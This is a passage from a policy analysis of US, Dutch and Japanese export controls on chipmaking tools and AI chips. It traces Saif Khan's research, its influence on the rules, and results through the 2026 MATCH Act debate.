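In 2019, the Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to block ASML from fulfilling a contract to sell an EUV scanner to SMIC. Van Gerven reports in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that the Dutch did not renew the export licence that year. They never formally refused it, but kept the application under review with no end date, and the contract expired before ASML delivered the machine.

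The Biden administration wanted Dutch and Japanese help controlling a much wider set of tools, but could not get a quick agreement. It published the American rule anyway, knowing that American companies would lose sales their foreign competitors could still make. In January 2023 Dutch and Japanese officials signed an agreement in Washington to adopt parallel controls. Estevez told WIRED that the administration had won them over by arguing that AI was the future.

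Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Dutch controls followed in September. They list machines defined by technology or performance, according to the English translation in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*. Neither government named China as the target.

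The Dutch required a licence for immersion scanners with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less. Overlay error is how far a scanner misplaces one layer relative to the layer beneath, and it is a sensible criterion because these errors add up in multipatterning. The rule covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models but not the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, which Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* describes as able to make 7 nm-class chips with multipatterning.

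In October 2023 the United States closed part of this gap by asserting control over the two older models when they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese fab. In a 2023 analysis, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) assumed that the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to this, and suggested that the Dutch may have preferred that Beijing blame Washington. In September 2024 the Dutch took over licensing for both models.

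In December 2024 the United States imposed controls on 24 more types of tool and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, including many Chinese toolmakers. It also extended the controls to a wider range of foreign-made tools, but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the controls still kept some immersion scanners only from particular Chinese companies, and that others in China could buy them.

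### The proposals and the rules compared

| Issue | Khan's proposal | The controls by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Chipmaking tools | Tools and AI chips together |
| Logic threshold | 28 nm or 16 nm preferred to 45 nm | 16/14 nm |
| Memory threshold | Not among the four he compared | 18 nm DRAM, 128-layer NAND |
| Licensing | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced fabs under the US rule |
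| Allies | All suppliers act together | United States alone in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands in 2023 |
| Immersion scanners | Controlled by the Netherlands and Japan | Newer models need a licence for any buyer in China; some older ones barred only from certain fabs |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Restricted jointly with allies | Restricted by the United States from 2022 |
| AI chips | Sales to most civilian buyers, with reporting | The most powerful barred for the whole country |

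The match on licensing is less certain than it appears in the table. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* points out that the Dutch can switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change. A Dutch licence requirement could therefore mean anything from a near-total ban to a formality.

The rules departed most from Khan's work in restricting AI chips. The administration began with Khan's theory that China should stay dependent on foreign chips, but WIRED reports that some officials came to think dependence was no longer enough, because Chinese developers could buy the best chips from American companies. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Banning sales of the best chips gave China more reason to make its own, which worked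 against one of Khan's reasons for controlling tools first.

The decision to act alone contradicted what Khan had published just as much, since he had called acting alone worse than doing nothing. The decision looks better in hindsight, because the Dutch and Japanese agreed within four months and might have taken much longer if the Americans had waited. That argument could also have been made in 2022, but Khan had not made it in his papers.

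### How much of this was Khan's doing

There are three kinds of evidence that the research influenced the export rules. Similarity of content is the least useful, because anyone who studied the supply chain would find the same few companies, and the step to fin-shaped transistors at 16 or 14 nm is an obvious place to draw a line. The NSCAI independently identified the three countries and the tools. CNAS's *Rewire* also urged deeper controls, coordinated with allies, on manufacturing equipment and its components.

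More unusual proposals are better evidence, but there are few of them. One is Khan's idea that cloud companies should check the identity of very large customers. Khan (2023), in *Statement of Saif Khan*, told a House committee that the Commerce Department was developing such a rule. But the rule may have another source, because President Trump had ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021 for cybersecurity reasons.

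It matters more that Khan and three colleagues went from writing about these controls to jobs where they could work on them, and WIRED's sources describe a direct connection between the two. Several of the former officials singled out Chhabra's skill and determination in getting the policy through the government. The sources were speaking afterwards, some anonymously, about a policy that some of them had helped to make, so they may have given their own circle too much credit. Still, their account is specific and fits the dates.

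The third kind is documented use. The clearest example is the NSCAI's two citations, which show that a federal commission relied on Khan for technical detail. There is less evidence here that the officials who wrote the rule relied on the commission, although Chris McGuire worked on its final report and then helped develop the controls.

However, much of the policy was under way before Khan could have affected it. The Dutch had held back EUV machines in the year the memo appeared. In March 2020, a month before he and Flynn published their fuller proposal, there were already reports that the Trump administration was preparing new restrictions on chipmaking tools. The action against Huawei that year gave officials a tested rule for controlling chips made abroad. Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, told WIRED that everyone had expected its use to end with Huawei. Estevez said his colleagues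 instead began using it "like candy".

Other officials also worked on policy for chipmaking tools. Thomas Krueger coordinated export control policy at the NSC from 2020 to 2022, including policy on semiconductor equipment, according to his Just Security biography. He had spent his earlier career on export controls at the State Department, so he apparently did not need a think tank to inform him about them. He had left for a law firm by June 2022, four months before the rule, so he deserves some credit for the groundwork but probably not for the final text. One former official said the White House team began working on tools during the presidential transition, when Khan was still at CSET. Estevez told CNAS (2022) that the rule was "business as usual" and part of a review of China policy that his bureau was already conducting.

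Khan's papers probably influenced the content of the controls more than the decision to impose them. Washington was already moving towards restricting the tools, and would very likely have done so in some form without him. The papers gave officials a detailed list of machines, countries and thresholds, and he and his colleagues were then in a position to use it. The decision to cut off AI chips came from others, or from a change of mind inside government.

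### The criticism of the funders

In 2023 Politico reported objections to Open Philanthropy's funding of AI policy staff in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said the money had given one network, closely tied to the effective altruism movement and leading AI companies, too much influence over policy, and that it drew attention to speculative dangers at the expense of present harms. CSET's position, as Murdick had put it, is that its researchers choose their own topics.

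The history of the tool controls supports part of the criticism, because a small group that agreed on the importance of computing power had unusually good access. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder, four of the center's staff joined the same White House, and the center's director sat on the commission that cited its work. WIRED also reports that some officials were explicitly thinking of artificial general intelligence (AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field), while the public justification was military modernisation and human rights.

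It is much harder to show that the money changed the outcome. The Trump administration had no such network behind it when it acted against EUV exports and Huawei. The CSET group also faced opposition. Estevez said that he and Chhabra "argued all the time", though about how to constrain China, not whether to, and Raimondo later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Estevez, who had spent more than three decades at the Pentagon, thought military planners would prefer a technologically weaker opponent whether or not an AI breakthrough was approaching.

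## Up to December 2026: the predictions, the results and the critics

In December 2019 Khan thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. Seven years later, the forecast has held as measured by sales. CSET compared toolmakers' revenue in 2019 and 2024, using figures the companies gave to the research firm TechInsights. China's share of the lithography market hardly changed, and Dutch and Japanese firms still had 96 per cent of it. Even in i-line tools, an old kind that prints with 365 nm light, SMEE had only 4 per cent.

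Chinese firms did better elsewhere, as Khan had expected:

| Tool | Gain in China's share, 2019 to 2024 (percentage points) | China's share in 2024 | Largest supplier in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Negligible | Negligible | Netherlands, 79% |
| Atomic layer deposition | None | Under 1% | Not given |
| All deposition | 6 | 7% | United States, 61% |
| Dry etching | 9 | 11% | United States, 59% |
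| Polishing | 8 | About 11% (in 2023) | United States, 60% |
| Testing of simple chips | 24 | 69% | China |

Market share lags behind capability. A new machine earns little while its maker develops it and a fab tests it, so a firm can be close to a working product and still have no sales. CSET also warns that the data omit tools a conglomerate makes only for itself. If a Huawei affiliate built a scanner for Huawei's own fabs, the scanner would not appear in the data.

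The figures can also overstate China's progress. Its share of a tool market rises when Chinese fabs buy more tools for old nodes, even if the tools get no better. Some of the gains also came from acquiring foreign companies. China now ties with Japan in machines that strip photoresist, largely because of Mattson, an American firm that Beijing E-Town bought in 2016.

### Chinese EUV and immersion tools

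The more important news since then is about machines with few or no sales. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Besides producing light, a machine used in a fab has to project an accurate pattern, align each layer with the last, and do this for thousands of wafers a week without breaking down. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines reached the market in 2019. China may well be quicker, since it knows the design works and has hired people who built it. But working chips in 2030 would still roughly match Khan's January 2021 estimate of at least a decade.

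The prototype shows a weakness in Khan's reasoning. He was right that know-how was the bottleneck and that people carry it with them. But he and his co-authors also observed that few Chinese engineers returned from foreign toolmakers, and a state can change that by paying enough.

Immersion tools are a more immediate threat to the forecast. SMEE planned to introduce a 28 nm immersion scanner by 2021 or 2022 but missed that schedule, as Khan, Mann and Peterson had suspected it would. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from another Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng. In July 2026 there were reports that Chinese immersion tools had gone into production. Production is a step beyond a prototype, but it doesn't show how many machines fabs have accepted or how well they work. If the tools are even moderately reliable, the prediction that China would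 eventually fall back to "at best, the 90 nm node" is wrong, because a mediocre immersion scanner can still make 28 nm chips.

Claims of Chinese chipmaking breakthroughs warrant some scepticism. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, written before the news of the EUV prototype, examines a lithography machine that the city of Hangzhou announced with a claimed line width of 8 nm. The machine draws circuits point by point with an electron beam, so it is useful for research but far too slow for mass production. CSIS adds that local governments and firms exaggerate because good news brings them money and recognition from Beijing, and that rumours of Chinese 5 nm capability had circulated for years and proved false.

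### SMIC's 7 nm chips

Critics of the controls often point out that SMIC was making 7 nm chips within a few years of the memo. TechInsights found one in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the US export rule. In August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor.

SMIC used immersion lithography with multipatterning, as TSMC did for its first 7 nm process. The finest lines an immersion scanner can print in one exposure repeat about every 76 nm. Double patterning halves that to 38 nm, just enough for the finest wires of a 7 nm chip, which repeat about every 40 nm. At 5 nm the wires repeat at intervals of under 30 nm, so the fab has to divide the pattern again, which adds steps and defects. SMIC can therefore go beyond 7 nm with the same machines, but at a rising cost.

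The machines came from ASML. According to CSIS, SMIC relied on scanners that China had stockpiled before the restrictions took effect. Khan had proposed denying China these tools. The Dutch did not require licences for the newer models until September 2023, nearly four years after the memo, and other Chinese buyers could still get the older ones after that. SMIC's success therefore neither refutes nor confirms the claim that a fab without immersion tools would be stuck at older nodes.

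It is better evidence for two narrower points. The first is that blocking EUV alone was not enough, which supports Khan's doubt that a 5 nm threshold would do much to limit capacity. The second is that delay made the policy governments could adopt in 2023 weaker than the one Khan described in 2019, because every scanner delivered before the controls can print chips for years.

For AI, how many advanced chips China can make matters more than whether it can make one. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025), which Khan co-wrote, estimated that China's output of AI chips would be only 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. It attributed this to shortages of both processors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. An October 2025 IFP report, also co-written by Khan, attributed the manufacturing bottleneck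 to the export controls on chipmaking tools. Khan was judging a policy that he had proposed and probably helped to carry out, but IAPS also concludes that the controls significantly set back China's production of AI chips.

The gap may since have begun to close. The IFP report also cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that SMIC's production of Huawei's AI processors would grow about 2.75 times between the first and last quarters of 2026. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, July 2026) argued that the controls had slowed China but that older chipmaking equipment was letting it narrow the gap in AI hardware.

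### Sales, diversion and retaliation

Khan expected toolmakers to lose Chinese revenue for about two years, but their sales to China grew. The House Select Committee found in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022 and about 39 per cent of those firms' total sales. Khan had projected that China would spend $13.2 billion on fab tools in 2021.

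This is less of a failure than it looks. He had estimated a total two-year loss of only $920 million for a threshold at 16 nm, close to the one the United States chose. Most of China's fabs were outside the ban and could keep buying, and many bought early because they feared tighter rules. He was wrong about the level of Chinese demand, which he had held constant. A wider ban would now cost much more than the $5.6 billion a year he calculated for the widest option. In the memo's figures, ASML got 15 per cent of its revenue from China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts China's share at nearly a third in 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026.

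Khan considered diversion too narrowly. He doubted that a company would buy tools for an old fab and then move them to an advanced one, and there is little sign that this became the main problem. Wafers are easier to move than scanners, and SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that SMIC had joined a restricted building in Shanghai to an unrestricted one with a bridge for carrying wafers. Companies could also buy tools in the name of a firm that was not yet on the Entity List. The Select Committee complained mainly about legal sales. American, Japanese and Dutch rules differed, so one country's toolmakers could supply customers that another's could not. Khan's proposed countrywide ban would have dealt with most of these problems, because nobody would have needed to distinguish between Chinese fabs.

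Ball (2025), a former White House adviser on AI, made the same point to a House subcommittee that November, saying that large gaps in the tool controls had "meaningfully enabled" China's rapid progress. Chris McGuire, who had helped develop the controls in government, also argued for tightening them at the hearing, in testimony titled *Protecting the Foundation*.

Khan's forecast about retaliation was right for a while. He had called the danger from gallium moderate, which seems fair. China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, a day after Washington announced new export controls on chipmaking tools. Chipmakers paid more for the metals but kept producing chips.

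In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in response to American tariffs, and some car factories abroad had to stop production. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls. These covered foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese material and required special review for chips at 14 nm and below. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, each government suspended its latest measure for a year.

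China had used its own chokepoint to get an American export control withdrawn, at least temporarily, which was more drastic than anything Khan had predicted. He had based his reasoning on rare-earth mining, where competitors can enter, although he knew that China did nearly all the refining. IFP's *Saif Khan* lists an October 2025 report on a government programme to secure America's rare-earth supply, so he seems to have taken the problem more seriously since then.

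### Did the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Researchers at CSIS argued in 2024 that the controls encourage China to replace foreign tools faster and push American companies out of Chinese supply chains. There is good evidence for the first part. CSET, where Khan developed the proposal, says the controls have "almost certainly" contributed to the demand for Chinese tools. China's share of the world market for polishing machines rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent a year later, just after the American rule, and nearly all the growth came from one firm, Hwatsing. SMIC and three other large Chinese chipmakers use Hwatsing's machines and give feedback that helps the firm improve them. Hunt, Khan and Peterson had written that Chinese toolmakers lacked that kind of collaboration.

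Another CSIS paper replied that Chinese support for the industry came before the controls, and that progress was fastest in tools no one had restricted. The first point is true. A national plan that predated the controls already treated lithography as a strategic technology, and the Made in China 2025 programme dates from 2015. The second point is weaker. China's largest gain in the CSET data was in testers for simple chips, where the controls hardly mattered, but those machines are also easier to build. Governments restrict the hardest tools, so one would expect slower progress there with or without a ban.

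American firms have lost some market share, though not much so far. Between 2019 and 2024 their share fell by 7 percentage points in polishing tools and 4 in dry etching tools, and stayed about level in deposition tools. It rose by 28 points in tools for advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together. These figures are worldwide, so the loss inside China could be larger.

The controls probably accelerated Chinese toolmaking. Khan's argument fails only if China gained more from that acceleration than it lost by being unable to buy the restricted machines, and output estimates for AI chips suggest that it has not. That could change if Chinese immersion tools work well, because the controls would then have led China to build a replacement for the tool on which his whole plan depended.

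### The arms-race objection

Other critics say the controls make the competition more dangerous. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that neither the United States nor China can win an AI arms race. In their view, trying to hold China back treats AI as a winnable contest, which makes conflict more likely and cooperation on safety harder.

Khan wanted chip sellers to report their customers so that exporting countries could find reckless AI projects and cut off their chips. That only works while the chips are on sale. In 2022 the United States barred sales of the most powerful chips to all of China, which left it little to withhold. This part of Khan's plan, which was meant to restrain an AI race, was therefore never really tried.

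One can still defend the controls on safety grounds, since a large lead gives American developers room to slow down, but that depends on whether they would use it. Khan's recent work puts more emphasis on the lead itself. The December 2025 IFP report says that the United States should keep the largest possible advantage in computing power, partly because AI may increasingly speed up AI research. Chinese officials who read that would have little reason to think the controls were meant to ease competition.

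### Khan's position since 2025

Khan is now a Distinguished Technology Fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP). In 2021 he wanted most Chinese customers to be able to buy advanced chips. In late 2025 he and his co-authors argued against selling China Nvidia's older H200 chip or the B30A, a version of the company's newest design.

They estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China, and that unlimited H200 sales would reduce that advantage to less than seven times. Chinese companies could then build training supercomputers as powerful as American ones for about 50 per cent more money. Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the end of 2027.

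Critics usually reply that refusing to sell chips to China pushes it to make its own, as Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues. Khan and his co-authors answered that Chinese fabs could not meet demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without displacing Huawei's. They also expected Beijing to reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington did.

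This fits Khan and Flynn's 2020 warning that restricting chips before tools would send buyers to Chinese fabs. By 2025, the tool controls had limited what those fabs could offer. But Khan's aim has changed from keeping China dependent on American chips to keeping it short of them. The Trump administration decided to allow H200 exports shortly after the report appeared, though according to Faisal, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China by December 2026.

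### The MATCH Act

The main dispute in 2026 was over the immersion tools that earlier rules had left partly uncontrolled. In April, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The sponsors' announcement, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts, 2026), describes the bill's targets as "chokepoint" tools that America's adversaries "cannot build themselves", which is very close to Khan's test.

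As introduced, the bill had three main parts:

- **A ban for the whole country.** No one could sell immersion scanners to any buyer in China. The ban also covered cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep holes at very low temperatures, but Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed them.
- **Five named chipmakers.** Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* lists SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. All their fabs would face restrictions on equipment, servicing and technical support.
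- **A deadline for allies.** The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, along with two bills on AI chips. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than 50 years, so the bill has a good chance of becoming law. As of 5 December, neither chamber had held its final vote on the act.

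The Dutch government calls the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, and that Europe's existing controls had "no leakage". His claim about leakage does not really address the Select Committee's complaint, which was mostly about sales that the rules allow. Germany also has a commercial interest, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts.

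Both sides can cite Khan's work. He wanted to keep immersion lithography tools from all of China and saw the foreign direct product rule as leverage over allies, but he also wanted governments to use that rule sparingly.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound within limits. It would have been stronger in 2019, because Chinese firms are already working on immersion scanners and the existing controls have given them plenty of reason to. The harder problem for the sponsors is that a ban is less useful once China can make the item, and Khan advised against controlling anything China could make.

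ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that writing the controls into law would make them almost impossible for a later administration to alter. That would stop a president from trading them away, as happened to the ownership rule in 2025. It would also take longer to drop a control that had stopped working.

Negotiators conceded the most on servicing. Khan and Flynn's 2020 projection depended on cutting it off, because a ban on sales alone leaves existing scanners running. The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) included a policy of denial for servicing at the listed fabs. By June, an amendment submitted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) reduced this to a licence requirement but kept a presumption of denial for new equipment. Under the December compromise, ASML would similarly need American permission to service restricted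 tools.

A complete ban on servicing would do the most damage to SMIC's 7 nm production, and would do it sooner than any ban on sales. The extent of the damage is uncertain because Chinese engineers have run ASML's machines for years and would have a strong incentive to learn to repair them. The ban would also cost ASML income from machines it has already sold and end its engineers' regular access to Chinese fabs. Under the compromise, the Commerce Department would decide case by case how much of these losses to accept, although the sponsors had intended to leave it less discretion.
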